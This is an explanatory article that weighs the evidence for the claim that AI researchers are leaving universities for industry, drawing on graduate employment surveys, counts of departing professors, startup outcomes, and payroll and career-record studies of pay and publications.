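# The AI brain drain thesis: researchers leaving universities for industry

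## The claim and the graduate surveys behind it

The AI brain drain thesis is the claim that companies are drawing artificial intelligence researchers out of universities, and that teaching, open science (research published for anyone to read, check and build on) and independent scrutiny of AI suffer as a result. "Brain drain" usually means the emigration of skilled people, but in this debate it means researchers leaving universities for companies, whether or not they move to another country.

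People tend to state the thesis as a single story, but it joins four claims:

- New AI PhDs mostly choose industry over universities.
- Professors leave too. Some give up the university post (a full departure), and others keep it while also working for a company (a partial departure).
- Students and open science are worse off because of these moves.
- Universities are losing the compute (the computing power needed to train and study AI models) and the independence to check what industry builds.

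Evidence for one part of the brain drain thesis is often poor evidence for another. For example, a university could lose several professors without its students being any worse off, and it could become unable to study the largest models even if nobody left.

The claim about new PhDs has the longest run of yearly data. A typical press version is Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), which put the share of AI-relevant PhDs taking private-sector jobs in 2023 at 70%, up sharply from two decades earlier. That percentage measures a flow, the people who enter a sector in one year, and not the stock, everyone who works in the sector at a given time. Universities can receive a shrinking share of each graduating class and still employ more AI researchers every year, as long as arrivals outnumber retirements and departures. The number of graduates they receive doesn't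 have to fall either, because the class itself may be growing, and in AI it grew a great deal.

### How the figures became prominent

The AI Index, a yearly statistical report on AI from Stanford University, did much to spread the claim. The AI Index (2021) listed "The industry shift continues" among its nine main takeaways. It reported that 65.7% of people who earned AI PhDs in North America in 2019 went into industry, up from 44.4% in 2010, a relative increase of 48%. Academia's share fell from 42.1% to 23.7% over the same years, a relative decrease of 44%. The same chapter also cited Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who had counted professors leaving for companies, and repeated their phrase "an unprecedented brain drain", so readers saw the graduate and professor figures together under that label.

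The 44% drop is a comparison of percentages, and the number of new AI researchers going to universities did not fall by nearly half.

### Where the counts come from

The source is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974. Each autumn, the Association surveys departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information science, rather than the graduates themselves. According to the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, each participating unit now names a liaison, who forwards parts of the form to the staff who can fill them in. A graduate's first job is therefore recorded only if someone in the department knows about it and reports it.

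*Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) reported 2,352 doctorates for the academic year 2023–24. Departments could not give a job for 641 of those graduates, and they gave no research specialty for 545. Some of the 545 presumably worked on AI, but no AI count includes them. Of the 314 departments that the Computing Research Association contacted, 157 (50%) replied, compared with 74% in 2010 and 80% in 1995. The Association does not scale the counts up to make up for the missing departments, so they are best read as a large sample.

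The figures also depend on what counts as AI. Taulbee lists robotics and computer vision as a separate specialty, although many people would call both AI. Including those graduates makes little difference to the split for the class of 2024, with industry's share at about 66%. Other definitions greatly change the number of graduates. Fortune counted 4,854 "AI-relevant" PhDs in mathematics and computer science at US universities for 2022, while the AI Index series includes 362 people for that year. Applying the 70% industry share to the larger figure gives about 3,400 industry recruits, but the Taulbee data show fewer than 300.

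### What the counts show

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the Taulbee counts for every year from 2010 to 2024. The table below shows six of those years. It covers new AI PhDs who found work in the United States or Canada, and the shares are percentages of the total across the three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share | Academia share |
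|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% | 47% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% | 34% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% | 26% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% | 33% |

Between 2010 and 2019, the number of new AI PhDs entering industry rose from 76 to 180, while the number entering academia fell about 10%, from 72 to 65. Nearly all of the change in shares came from companies hiring more. If they had hired 76 again in 2019, academia's share would have been about 45%, only slightly below its 2010 share.

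The timing does not fit a simple story of poaching either. Academia's intake fell most between 2010 and 2015, from 72 to 42, while industry's varied between 64 and 101 with no clear trend. After 2015, academic intake recovered as company hiring rose sharply. The counts are small and the set of respondents changes, so any single year is weak evidence. Still, if companies had been taking people whom universities would otherwise have hired, academic hiring would probably have shrunk as industry hiring surged.

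The limited number of university posts could also explain a falling academic share. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that in 2025, the responding units across all of computing tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and filled 303, many of them with people who already held a job at another school. The same units awarded about 2,200 doctorates that year. When PhD programmes grow faster than faculties, the share of graduates who become academics has to fall, whether or not companies recruit them.

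Industry may still account for some of the unfilled posts. The most common reason units gave for a post staying empty, in 45 of 98 responses, was that candidates had turned the offer down. The Association did not record where those candidates went. They may well have gone to companies, which pay more, or to rival universities.

### The turn after 2022

From 2022 to 2024 the pattern reversed. The number of graduates entering industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI, whose publication had done much to spread the numbers behind the thesis, concluded that this "challenges the narrative" of an exodus of experts from academia, or a "brain drain".

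The text of the 2026 edition gives industry's share as 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024, while the chart beside it puts the 2024 share at 62.75%. Both 2024 figures are correct, but they have different denominators. The 65% is 288 of the 442 graduates who went to industry, academia or government. The 62.75% is 288 of 459, a total that also includes 17 people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. The 77% for 2022 is 280 of 362, calculated on the same basis as the 65%, so industry's share fell by about twelve points. Comparing the 77% with the 62.75% would overstate the fall by more than two points.

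The shares in the 2021 edition are based on the wider total, since 180 people are 65.7% of 274, not of the 249 in the table. The right comparison over the longer period is therefore between 65.7% in 2019 and 62.75% in 2024. Industry's share has fallen only about three points from the level that caused the alarm. Academia's share has recovered from 23.7% in 2019 to 31.6% in 2024, but is still well below the 42.1% of 2010.

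The web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), is even less precise. It describes the share of graduates going to industry as flat, but the number was flat and the share fell. It also attributes all of the growth since 2022 to academia, although academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, with eight going to industry and six to government. Neither error affects the direction of the change.

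### Does the verdict hold?

"Exodus of experts" suggests that established researchers are leaving universities, but a table of first jobs doesn't include them. Universities could hire twice as many new PhDs and still lose their best-known professors in the same year, so the 2022–24 figures count, at most, against the claim about graduates.

Even there, much depends on what an "academic job" is. Siek and Batten broke the 145 academic jobs of 2024 down by type:

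| Type of academic job, new AI PhDs, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral post | 62 |
| Tenure-track post | 38 |
| Research post | 21 |
| Teaching post | 15 |
| Job in another computing department | 9 |

Only about a quarter of the academic jobs were tenure-track posts, which are professorships that are permanent or can become so. Those jobs went to roughly 8% of all the new AI PhDs whose situation the departments knew. The largest group in academic jobs were postdocs, who hold temporary research posts and will be on the job market again within a few years. Some of them will end up in companies, even though the survey recorded them as entering academia.

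Postdocs are a common route to a professorship, though. According to the Computing Research Association, 38% of the assistant professors hired by computing units in 2025 whose previous position is known came from a postdoc, and only 17% came straight from a PhD. A rise in postdocs now could well lead to more professors later. It could also mean more people competing for the same number of posts, and a survey of first jobs can't show which.

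Most of the AI graduates who joined companies in 2024 stayed in research. Of the 288, 213 took research jobs and 59 took jobs outside research. Most of the other 16 were unclassified.

The US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates, which surveys graduates directly, provides a separate check on whether the turn was real. Its response rate is consistently above 90%, against an average of 73% for Taulbee among US institutions, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The survey does not single out AI, but its figures for computing as a whole moved the same way. In the 2022 table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 20.9% of graduates with a definite job, excluding postdocs, were going to academia and 71.0% to industry. In the center's 2024 table, *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation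 plans*, the figures were 30.3% and 63.0%.

Multiplying out those percentages gives approximate headcounts, which are more informative than the shares. Tenure-track jobs rose from about 165 to about 235 and planned postdocs from about 325 to about 440, while industry jobs fell from about 880 to about 800. The academic gain in computing therefore included tenure-track jobs as well as temporary posts, which is the best evidence for Stanford HAI's reading.

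In the same tables, the share of graduates still looking for a job or a place to study rose from 18.6% to 22.0%, or about 130 more people. A weaker market for PhDs in companies would explain both this rise and the move towards academia, whereas universities becoming more attractive would explain only the move. Some of the new academics were probably people whom companies did not want that year, though neither survey asked about motives.

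The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* followed 63 units that had reported every year from 2020 to 2025, so that changes in who replied could not create a false trend. Among their US-awarded computing PhDs with known outcomes, 63.1% of the class of 2022 went to industry. Two years later the share was down to 54.8%, but it recovered to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and dropped to 33.1% in 2025.

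These figures confirm that the dip happened, because it appears within a fixed group of departments. It was also short, and industry regained about four-fifths of its lost share within a year. The figures cover every computing specialty, so AI graduates may have behaved differently, and among all the US departments that replied in 2025, the outcome was unknown for 578 of 2,093 graduates. But industry's share had fallen together in AI and in computing as a whole, so it would be a little surprising if the two had diverged during the recovery. The safer reading is that hiring swings from year to year around a level of roughly two new PhDs going to industry for every one going to academia, since neither a steady drain nor a lasting reversal fits the data well.

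### What a survey of first jobs leaves out

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics cautions that its survey captures a point in time, and the same is true of Taulbee. Neither survey follows graduates past their first job. A postdoc who joins a company in 2026 is still counted as an academic in the 2024 figures, and a company researcher who later returns to a university is still counted in industry. Such returns do occur. Computing units reported the origin of 414 people they hired in 2025, and 55 of them came from industry, mostly into teaching and other posts off the tenure track.

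The counts also don't measure the quality of the graduates. If companies hired the twenty most promising people in a class of sixty, the table would look the same as if they had hired twenty at random. Many people who worry about the brain drain worry that companies are hiring the most promising people, and headcounts can't show whether they are.

Taulbee's job data cover only people who completed their degrees, so they omit students who leave early. This gap could hide the departures that the brain drain thesis predicts. If companies recruited students in the third year of a PhD, those students would reduce the number of doctorates awarded but would not be counted as industry hires, and industry's measured share might even fall.

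Taulbee covers only departments in the United States and Canada, and the AI Index series keeps only the graduates who found work in those two countries. For 2024, that leaves out 24 AI PhDs who went abroad and 58 whose location their departments did not report. These surveys therefore cannot show whether the brain drain thesis is more or less true of Britain, Germany or China than of the United States.

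## Head counts of departing professors and the effect on their students

The evidence on professors already in post comes from counts of departures. The first systematic count, by the finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, covers AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Journal of Finance, 2024), also tests whether students at those universities went on to found fewer AI startups.

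### Counting the departures

According to their full manuscript of July 2022, Gofman and Jin built the count from LinkedIn, where people post their own career histories. They searched for profiles that combined "Professor" with terms such as "machine learning", and looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for three large AI conferences. This produced 14,532 profiles. After removing adjunct, clinical and research professors, they had 4,086 profiles of tenured and tenure-track professors, and they checked each for a move to a company or an additional company job.

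The study found that 211 professors had departed, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded startups. Of the 211, 141 left their universities fully and 70 left partially, so a third still had a university post. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 professors, all tenured, more than any other university.

The number of professors leaving each year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Slightly different figures in an update in the 2021 AI Index show departures falling from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019. One year's fall is weak evidence of a change in trend, especially as some people are slow to update their profiles after a move.

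Gofman and Jin's count is probably too low. When they checked four universities in detail, their LinkedIn sample covered 71% of the AI professors on average. If they missed departing professors at the same rate, the true total would be closer to 300. The undercount may be smaller, because professors who move to companies may be more likely than their colleagues to keep a LinkedIn profile.

Gofman and Jin also used citations to estimate how influential the leavers were. Between 2005 and 2011, departing professors held around 5% of the citations of all AI professors at their universities, and by 2018 they held almost 19%. This average covers only universities that lost somebody that year, so it doesn't mean that North American universities as a whole lost a fifth of their AI research. Some of the rise may also be due to universities losing more professors at once. The 40 departures of 2018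 came from 21 universities, about two each, and two leavers will usually hold more citations than one. The measure also counts partial departures in full.

### The effect on students' startups

To measure harm to students, Gofman and Jin turned to Crunchbase, a database of startups. They identified 504 people who had graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI startups. For each university and graduating class, they calculated a departure rate: the number of AI professors who left in a year divided by the number the university had, averaged over the six years before the class graduated. They then estimated this equation:

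ln(1 + Fⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βDⱼₜ + φRⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

F is the number of people who graduated from university j in year t and later founded an AI startup. D is the departure rate, R is the rank of the university's computer science department, and ε is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The university fixed effect, θ, absorbs anything constant about a university, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. The year fixed effect, α, absorbs anything that affects every university in the same year, such as recent graduates having had less time to found a company. β then measures whether a university's output of founders grew more slowly than other universities' after it lost an unusual number of professors.

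The departures of tenured professors accounted for the effect. Their coefficient was −2.596 and the standard deviation of the tenured departure rate was 0.02, so a one-standard-deviation increase in that rate corresponds to about 5% fewer AI founders. The manuscript's introduction attributes this 5% to departures four to six years before graduation, but the calculation uses the whole six-year window.

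A rise of 0.02 is roughly one more tenured professor leaving a group of eight over six years. The 5% fall applies to one plus the number of founders, because the outcome is the logarithm of that sum. The average university produced 0.667 AI founders a year, so its fall is about 0.08 of a founder a year, or one founder every twelve years. That is very few people, but it is about an eighth of the average, which is a larger share than 5%.

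In a second regression, Gofman and Jin compared the startups' early funding, up to and including series A, which is typically the first large round of venture capital. They held constant the founder's university, the startup's city and founding year, and characteristics such as the founder's degree. An increase of one standard deviation in tenured departures four to six years before the founder graduated was associated with 20% less early funding, a difference of $1.66 million compared with an average of $8.32 million.

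The table below gives the main results for one standard deviation more departures. "None clear" means that the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Tenured, 4–6 years before graduation | Tenured, 1–3 years before | Untenured, either period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI founders | Fewer | None clear | None clear |
| Early funding of AI startups | 20% less | 17% less | None clear |
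| Number of other IT founders | None clear | None clear | None clear |
| Early funding of other IT startups | None clear | None clear | None clear |

The size of the funding effect is hard to believe, though its direction seems more trustworthy. One standard deviation in that regression was 0.012, which is about one tenured professor leaving a group of 28 over three years. It would be surprising if that reduced later startups' early funding by a fifth. Crunchbase also had funding amounts for only 276 of the 432 AI startups.

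### Rival explanations

A budget crisis or a local slump might drive out professors and also discourage students from founding companies. Such a shock should also have affected the founders of other IT startups. Gofman and Jin examined 1,531 such founders from the same 84 universities and found that none of nine departure measures had a significant effect on their number or their funding. A slump in the university's city is also an unlikely explanation, because 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city, and the effect of departures was larger for them than for those who stayed.

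These checks are good evidence against a general decline, but they can't rule out a change specific to AI at one university. An AI group that was falling behind might lose its tenured professors and also teach its students less. Or companies might discover a strong group, hire its professors first and its graduates a few years later, so that the graduates took jobs instead of founding startups. Gofman and Jin thought the second possibility unlikely because the effect was strongest at universities with top-ten computer science departments, where recruiters would hardly need four to six years to find talented students. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it directly.

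Gofman and Jin tested whether the best students had stopped enrolling at universities that lost professors, using data on 424 AI PhD students who had won prestigious fellowships early in their studies. Universities that had recently lost professors did not enrol significantly fewer of these students. However, with so few fellowships spread over nine years, the test could easily have missed a moderate fall. It also covered only PhD students, and only 26% of the AI founders had PhDs.

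Departing professors might also have hired the students who would otherwise have founded companies. If so, students should have founded fewer startups when the professors' startups had more money for hiring. Gofman and Jin found no such pattern for money raised before the students graduated.

Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that students learned less about AI, and the results fit this fairly well. The effect came mainly from the departures of professors of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. It was significant for founders with master's degrees and PhDs but not for those with only a bachelor's. Departures four to six years before the students graduated also had a larger effect than later ones, which Gofman and Jin took to mean that students lost most when a professor left before they arrived.

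However, the timing evidence is weaker than it looks. An American PhD often takes five or six years, so a professor who left four to six years before a PhD student graduated may have left after that student arrived. A master's degree takes one or two years, so many of the later departures also happened before master's students enrolled. The two periods fit four-year bachelor's degrees best, but bachelor's graduates are the group for whom the effect was not significant.

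### What startups can and cannot show

The data contain few founders, and it's hard to tell how concentrated they are. The manuscript lists 125 AI founders from Stanford over nine graduating classes, but it also gives 11 as the most from any university in one year, which would allow Stanford at most 99. The main result held under several changes of method, including restricting the sample to universities with at least five AI professors. The sparse data therefore cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the main result.

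Startups are also only one possible outcome for students. Gofman and Jin did not measure what students learned, how good their research was or whether they found good jobs. Other writers have stretched the findings further. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* describes a crisis for open source software and cites the 211 departures as its clearest evidence, although Gofman and Jin did not study open source.

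Gofman and Jin's study gives moderately good evidence that losing senior AI professors reduces one kind of student success, but it does not establish whether society lost overall. The departing professors' startups raised $23 million on average in less than two years, and larger companies bought a fifth of them. Other departing professors did corporate research that may have been more useful than what they could have done at a university. Gofman and Jin explicitly left the short-term economic benefits and the long-term effects on welfare to later research.

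### Departures reported in 2026

The count of departures ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and much of the evidence since then consists of reports of individual professors leaving. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information listed professors who had joined leading AI companies that year. 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) summarised the list for a Chinese financial news site in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had gone to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California to Google DeepMind. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply that year.

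The Atlantic made a rough tally the same summer and found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

Companies are also hiring professors from outside computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from July 2026, names the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who joined Google. In September, the dean of Stanford's business school, Sarah Soule, said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reported that Jones and another of the school's professors, Andrew Hall, would be away that year. Gofman and Jin would have counted such people only if they did AI research, so the newer lists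 partly cover a broader group of professors than theirs did.

These reports show that prominent people are moving, but they can't show how fast universities are losing professors. Calculating that rate requires the number of departures in a fixed period and the number of professors who could have left, with "professor" defined the same way in both counts. The Atlantic's figure of 80 is a total at one point in time, and it includes people who may have moved many years earlier.

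The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated from publication records accessed in 2021 that at least 900 tenure-track professors at US universities could supervise PhD research in AI. If The Atlantic's 80 all came from that group, the tally is consistent with a loss of under 1% a year over ten years or about 9% in a single year.

The 40 departures in 2018 would be a little over 4% of the 900. This is only a rough yearly rate, because the LinkedIn search missed some departures, 900 is a minimum, and the count of departures includes Canada. Still, it suggests a loss that a department could absorb for one year but would find difficult to absorb for ten.

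### Leave and return

Many of the recent moves are leaves of absence rather than resignations, so whether these researchers count as lost depends mostly on whether they come back. Jones, Korinek, Imas and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman were all on leave from their universities, and Jain also joined Google DeepMind on leave. In July it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

Gonzalez said universities would like academics to spend time in industry, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and come back to teach them. He expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry instead. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with graduate students who have very limited equipment.

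The best available figure is consistent with that view but doesn't settle the matter. 爱范儿 reported that about 70% of the researchers who moved to industry in a 2026 working paper were still at companies five years later. The paper appears to be *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 AI researchers through US employment records. The data include many researchers who had no university post to return to. Tenured professors on leave do have one, so they may return more often than the remaining 30% would suggest.

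Leave can still hurt a department while it lasts. The professor isn't there to teach but still holds the post, so the department may be unable to hire a permanent replacement.

Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune, many of the top corporate laboratories let established academics keep a university appointment at least part-time, so they could continue teaching and training students. In 2025, some professors saw no change in this practice, while Anasse Bari of New York University thought competition for talent had made it less common. If Bari is right, the same number of moves would now harm teaching more than in 2018, when many of the professors counted had only partly left their universities.

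### Faculty numbers and teaching shortages

Computing departments have remained large while professors have been leaving, and they plan to grow. According to Stanford HAI, departments in the United States and Canada had 6,683 faculty in computer science, computer engineering and information in 2024–25, including 4,220 on the tenure track. The total also includes instructors, researchers and postdocs. The Computing Research Association projects a total of 7,501 by 2026–27, with tenure-track professors making up 501 of the 818 additions. Growth may well fall short of this because many assistant professorships stayed empty in 2025.

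These figures make it implausible that companies are emptying computing departments. But they can't show whether AI groups in particular are shrinking, and a new assistant professor doesn't immediately replace a senior one who ran a large laboratory.

Universities can also be short of teachers without losing any. CSET examined three explanations for shortages in AI teaching: companies poaching professors, too few new PhDs wanting academic jobs, and universities creating too few posts. Nobody keeps a national record of who teaches AI, so CSET used figures for all of computer science. Between 2011 and 2020, student numbers in the departments surveyed tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262. Faculty numbers grew only 43%, from 4,363 to 6,230, mostly through teaching posts off the tenure track. The number of students per faculty member rose from about 14 to 29.

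Departments responded by limiting student places. In a 2018 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of the departments that replied had limited enrolment in popular courses or were considering it, and more than 40% had raised admission requirements for the major or planned to.

CSET concluded that companies do poach professors but that the main problem was too few new posts, possibly because universities lacked the money for them. The arithmetic strongly supports this. To keep the 2011 ratio, the departments would have needed about 13,100 faculty in 2020, nearly 6,900 more than they had. If none of the 211 professors whose departures Gofman and Jin counted over fifteen years had left, that gap would have been about 3% smaller. Professors in other areas of computing left for companies too, but it would take a very large number of them to change this conclusion.

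Poaching could still be the main problem for advanced training. A university can hire a lecturer for an introductory course much more easily than a supervisor for a PhD in deep learning. The startup results also suggest harm to students with advanced degrees. CSET's data end in 2020 and don't separate AI professors from the rest, so they are of little use for measuring the loss of professors who can supervise advanced AI students.

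The pressure on introductory teaching may now be easing. Stanford HAI reports that enrolment in computer science majors at four-year US universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. Demand for advanced teaching was still rising in the latest figures, with the number of master's graduates in AI software fields growing 17% between 2023 and 2024.

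## Career records: pay, moves and later publications

Tracking what departing researchers earn and publish afterwards takes records that follow the same people from one employer to the next, which head counts don't do. Two teams of economists have built such records. Akcigit and colleagues found their 42,000 AI researchers by matching people who had published academic papers to US payroll records for 2001 to 2021, held by the Census Bureau. They classed someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more papers in AI, or in a related field such as data science, than in anything else.

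### Growth in both sectors

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. These figures cover all the researchers, not just new graduates, so they show that the overall balance has moved towards companies. But the number at universities also grew, from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from about 3,500 to 22,500. "Drain" is a poor description of these totals, since universities ended up with about three times as many AI researchers as they started with.

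In these data, "industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, where many of the over-45s who left universities went. Anyone who publishes a single paper counts as a researcher from then on, so a former student who published once in 2008 and has written ordinary software ever since is still counted as an industry AI researcher. People like this inflate industry's share of researchers, and they may be one reason its share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

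### Who leaves universities

The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, while among those aged 40 or over it was much lower, rising from 0.8% to 1.1%.

Many of the younger researchers who left were probably graduating students. Universities often pay PhD students as teaching or research assistants, so a student who has published a paper and then joins a company counts as an academic who left. Suppose a third of the under-40s were PhD students, a fifth of those students graduated each year, and two-thirds of the graduates went to industry. Graduation would then produce an exit rate of about 4.4% even if no professors moved. These proportions are only illustrative. A growing share of students would also raise the exit rate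 over time, even if nobody became keener to leave. Average academic pay in AI fell 22% in real terms over the period, and Akcigit and colleagues think the likely reason is that PhD students and adjuncts made up a growing share of the field.

The rate for the over-40s mostly avoids this problem, so it is the better guide to professors. It rose by more than a third, but still only about one in ninety left in 2021. That is well below the roughly 4% that the LinkedIn count suggested for 2018. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, though, because the payroll group also includes lecturers and research staff.

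Akcigit and colleagues also found that after 2017, the yearly rate at which under-40s left for companies with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of this shift towards large old firms may come from Google, a very large recruiter, crossing the age limit. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to count as an old firm at any point in the data. The rise in total moves is therefore a more reliable finding than the split between old and new firms.

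### Pay and second jobs

Pay is an obvious reason to leave, and the gap between industry and university pay widened greatly at the top. The table shows yearly earnings from a researcher's main job, in 2015 dollars.

| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Top 1%, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10%, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10%, academia | $183,500 | $185,700 |

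The gap between industry and university pay at the threshold for the top 1% of earners grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, but only around 225 people in industry earned enough to be in that group. The gap at the top-10% threshold, which is more relevant to an ordinary successful professor, grew from about $53,000 to about $332,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they exclude unexercised stock options.

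Most people who move gain far less than these gaps suggest. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had changed as it did for researchers who moved between universities. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

Academics can also earn money from companies without leaving their universities. Between 2001–16 and 2017–21, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% to 11.5%, and the share of their earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Across all fields of science, both figures barely changed. The actual levels are higher because payroll records miss consulting and contract work. The records also classify people by their highest-paying job, so the exit rates include some professors who still work at a university but earn more from a company.

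### Conference papers as a route into companies

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched 150,000 people who had written computer science conference papers to the career histories they had posted online. A little under half of them reported having lived or worked in the United States.

Career records show where PhD graduates worked three years after finishing, by which time some of the postdocs in the graduate surveys would have moved on. The share in academia fell from about 61% of the class of 2005 to 47% of the class of 2020, and the share in tenure-track posts from 26% to 15%. Over the same period, the share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments, which gives some support to the worry that companies are taking the most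 promising researchers, not just more of them.

Miserocchi and colleagues then asked whether success in academic research causes people to join these six firms. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes the referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Papers with middling scores could be either accepted or rejected, so some authors missed out largely through bad luck.

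The study covered 17,789 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work at one of the six firms. Accepted authors differed from rejected ones in several ways, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones. After weighting, the two groups had the same averages for age, education, job history and two measures of the referees' scores. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' careers changed.

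Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect reached 9.4 points by the third year for students and postdocs, but was around 2 points for other academics.

This is good evidence that companies recruit people based on their academic publications. However, the accepted papers still had an average score 0.38 points higher after the weighting, so companies may have responded to better work as well as to the acceptance itself. The estimate also doesn't show how many of these people universities lost, because a student who joined Google instead of a smaller company raises it just as much as one who gave up an academic career.

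Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on employment at the six firms only for men. For women, acceptance raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points one to two years later. This part of the analysis included only 728 women, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference is consistent with the payroll data, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

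### Papers and patents after a move

Both teams measured how researchers' output changed after a move. People who change jobs may differ from people who don't, so both compared movers with other movers.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Any employer outside higher education | One of six large technology firms |
| Comparison group | Researchers moving between universities | Researchers taking tenure-track posts |
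| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Papers | 65% fewer | 57% fewer |
| Patents | 530% more | Not measured |

Akcigit and colleagues compared people of the same age and field who moved in the same year. They included only those who had spent four years in academia before moving and then stayed in their new sector for four years, so the estimates exclude people who soon went back.

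The increase in patents looks large because the starting level was so low. Before moving, the future industry researchers averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year. The estimated change is therefore about 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents per person per year. The patent estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from roughly twice the earlier rate to 18 times that rate. The chance of receiving any patent in a given year rose from 4% to about 10%, so about nine in ten movers still received none that year.

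The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, at between 57% and 71%, and the second study found a similar drop with different data. Company policy may not explain all of it, because some movers took jobs that involve no research. Tenure-track professors are also a demanding comparison group, since they must publish to keep their posts and often put their names on their students' papers. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that the output of people joining the six firms fell sharply in absolute terms, which a productive comparison group can't explain.

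From these results, they roughly estimate that the public record is missing about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computing papers a year because researchers chose the six firms over academic posts. They treat the estimate with caution because future company researchers were publishing increasing numbers of AI papers before they moved. If these researchers were doing so to attract recruiters, their output might have fallen anyway, and the estimate is too high, but it is too low if their output would have kept rising. The trends outside AI were roughly parallel before the move, so the 65% fall in non-AI papers is more reliable than the 46% fall in AI papers.

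Another reason to think 1,050 is too high is that the calculation assumes everyone who joined a company could have had an academic career, although universities have a limited number of posts. If a university hires somebody else for the post a recruit would have taken, that person writes papers too. The loss to public research is then the difference between the two people's output, which could be large for an exceptional researcher but is smaller than the recruit's whole output.

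### Novelty and influence

The number of papers is a poor measure of their value. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers who moved to industry gained citations only temporarily. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used a large database of publications and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their work afterwards tended to be less novel and less influential.

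*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, reports that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The figure appears to come from the same 2025 study. It is a model's estimate comparing two very different groups, so it doesn't mean that most top-cited early-career researchers leave.

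However, Miserocchi and colleagues found that among people who joined the six firms, high-impact AI papers (those in the top tenth for citations) became more common after the move, while high-impact work in other areas of computing became rarer. Part of the AI result may come from selection, because the measure excludes work with no citations, and movers were about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited. A company that releases only its best work will have a higher share of high-impact papers than a university that releases nearly everything.

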